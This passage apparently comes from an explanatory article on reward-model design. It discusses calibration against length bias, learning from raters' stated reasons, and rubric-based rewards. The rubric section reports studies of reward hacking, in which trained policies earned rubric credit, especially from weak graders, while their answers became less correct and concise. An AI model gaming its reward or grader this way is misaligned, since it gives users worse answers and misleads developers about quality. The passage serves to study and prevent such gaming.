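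Across five datasets, CallM reduced length-related error by a median of about 60 percent and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points. Naming the length groups reduced the remaining error by about a third. These results are impressive for a method of predicting raters.

Multicalibration can't separate two paths by which one feature affects the labels, though, because the labels reflect both. For comparisons like A against B, a multicalibrated judge has to give A the raters' 80 percent, while the path-specific reward gives it 65 percent, a bias of 15 points by CallM's definition. The paper warns that the method inherits the labels' flaws and doesn't show whether a feature causes the judge's errors.

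If the labels Y recorded which answer left its readers understanding more, the rater's impression would no longer be part of the target, and calibration would remove the impression's influence without a causal graph. However, CallM corrects only comparisons, and training a policy usually requires a score for each response.

### Reasons that raters state

One can ask raters why they chose a response instead of leaving the model to infer the reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. Size and color explain the choice equally well until the person says "because it picks up the large box".

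Their method, ReCouPLe, takes comparisons with such reasons. A language model turns each reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each robot trajectory into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ + φ_rest

The reward splits in the same way, into a part along the stated reason and a remainder. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the choice, and the strict version penalizes any difference between the two remainders' rewards. This encourages the model to rely on the stated reason but doesn't guarantee that it will.

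In simulated tasks, the larger cube always had the same color during training, and the researchers then swapped the colors. With two tasks, a model that ignored the reasons predicted the preferred trajectory with 60 percent accuracy for picking up the cube and 82 percent for placing it. Using the reasons raised accuracy to 82 and 94 percent. In a version with four tasks, the strict method did worse on one of them, 86 percent against 91. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on the picking task was still 78 percent. A program generated the reasons, so they were always true.

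In principle, a rater's reason can identify a route as well as a feature. "The table made the prices easy to compare" refers to help, and "it looked professional" refers to impression. ReCouPLe would need a representation in which help and impression are different directions, and nobody has tested that on text. Raters would also have to know why they preferred a response. A rater who was merely impressed by a table might sincerely say it was clearer, just as the readers of AI margin notes found them easier without any measurable benefit.

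### Written rubrics

A rubric states the permissions directly. In the usual form, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each prompt comes with a list of criteria and weights, and a language model decides whether the response meets each one. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ w_k · g_k / Σ w_k

where g_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The formula guarantees only that nothing outside the list earns credit, and only if the grader makes no mistakes.

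Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with a weak and a strong grader and checked the results with three more capable models. On medical questions with the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete by the rubric's standard but less correct, concise and relevant. Criteria that reward the presence of something were associated with longer answers, so a rubric can reintroduce a preference for length without mentioning length.

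*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make rubric-based rewards harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes using a graph of which criteria depend on which, to keep responses from earning points for a criterion after failing a more basic one. With such a graph, a table could earn credit only if the content compares several items on the same points.

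Rubrics come closest to separating the two routes if their criteria describe effects on the reader. The criterion "A reader can find the cheapest plan with 10 gigabytes of data" rewards a table only for helping the reader, whereas "Uses a table" also rewards the impression the table makes. A clear paragraph can meet the first criterion too. The grader may still score a response higher because it looks good. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear how reliably editing a rubric's criteria changes the behavior of the policies trained on it.

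### Where a simpler rule is enough

Developers don't need a graph for a feature that has only a blocked path. They can remove all influence of triple spaces or stray exclamation marks, for example, and lose almost nothing. Agreement with a stated opinion on factual questions is nearly as simple to handle, because adding an opinion to the prompt doesn't change either of the answers being compared. A developer can add right and wrong opinions to existing comparisons, keep the label on the correct answer, and train on the result.

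Rules for length and tables in explanations are harder to write. The most practical one is probably to use an ordinary reward model trained on labels that record which answer readers understood better. Where such labels cost too much, criteria about what a reader can do could replace them. This requires no path-specific calculation, but someone still has to decide that these features should be rewarded for their effect on comprehension. The developer could then calculate V on a sample of edited responses to see whether the new scores still give length or tables too much credit, or now give them too little.
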